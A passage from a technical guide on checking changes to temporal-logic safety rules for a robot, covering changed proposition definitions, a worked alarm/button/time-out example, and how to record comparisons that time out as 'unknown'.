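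Suppose "reset" used to be true only when someone pressed a button. A programmer now also makes it true after a ten-minute time-out. The formula hasn't changed, so a comparison will show that the old and new rules are equivalent, even though the robot can now start moving again with nobody there.

If the team can write both definitions in terms of simpler propositions, it can put them into the formulas before comparing:

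G(alarm → (stop U button))

G(alarm → (stop U (button ∨ timeout)))

The second formula is weaker than the first, and {alarm, stop} ; {timeout} ; cycle{ ∅ } is a new-only trace. In this trace, the robot stops for the alarm and moves again after the time-out, although nobody has pressed the button.

Some definitions are too complicated for this, for example when a camera and an image classifier decide whether a person is nearby. The team can then run both versions of the code on the same recordings and look for steps where the letters differ. This is ordinary testing, so it can miss differences. In either case, a change to the code that computes a proposition should trigger a review, even if the formula hasn't changed.

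### When the comparison doesn't finish

A comparison can end with a distinguishing trace, with a proof that none exists, or without an answer because it ran out of time or memory. The last two are easy to confuse in a script. Spot's `exclusive_word` returns None when two automata are equivalent, so a script that also returns None after a time-out will report every timed-out comparison as an equivalence.

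Policy checkers have the same problem. Torlak explains that stating certain conditions for all users and resources at once leads to time-outs and "unknown" results. The framework avoids this by stating the conditions only for the finite set of items the policies can refer to, and Torlak proves that this loses no real counterexamples.

The record should list an unfinished comparison as "unknown", with the time limit. Partial results may still be enough, depending on the purpose. A single distinguishing trace shows that a change is not a refactoring, even if the search in the other direction never finishes, but confirming a refactoring takes a complete search in both directions. To confirm a tightening, only the search for new-only traces has to finish, although the reviewer still needs old-only traces to judge whether the change is wise.

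If the necessary search doesn't finish, the team can ask for the rewrite in smaller steps and compare each new version with the one before it. If every pair is equivalent, the final version is equivalent to the original. The team can also search all lassos up to some length and record the result, for example "no difference up to length 6". Until a complete search succeeds, the old version should stay in use.
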